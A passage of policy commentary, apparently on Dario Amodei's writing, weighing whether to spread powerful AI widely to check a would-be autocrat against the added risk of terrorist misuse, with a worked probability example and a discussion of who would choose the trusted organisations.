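Several of these safeguards depend on spreading powerful AI more widely, so that a ruler's opponents have tools as good as his. But terrorists and other small groups could use the same tools to cause enormous destruction. Amodei lists this separately from the danger that a powerful person could use AI to seize control, though reducing one danger can increase the other.

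Suppose a model could help its users make a virus capable of starting a pandemic, and each user had a one in ten million chance of using it that way in a given year. If a million people had the model, the chance of such an attack would be almost 10 per cent a year. If only 1,000 organisations had it, at the same odds, the chance would be about 0.01 per cent a year. Those organisations could include Congress, the courts, all the states, the main parties, newspapers and universities, which might be enough to keep a president in check.

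Developers could also share some abilities more widely than others. An opposition party needs help reading laws, checking budgets and defending its computers, but not working with biological viruses. Useful and dangerous abilities are harder to separate in hacking, because the skills people use to find and repair a weakness can also be used to exploit it.

Someone would still have to choose the thousand organisations. The government is the obvious candidate because it knows most about terrorist threats, but a president could leave his opponents off the list and cite those threats as the reason. In China the party would choose, and it could give the same reason for keeping the strongest AI to itself.
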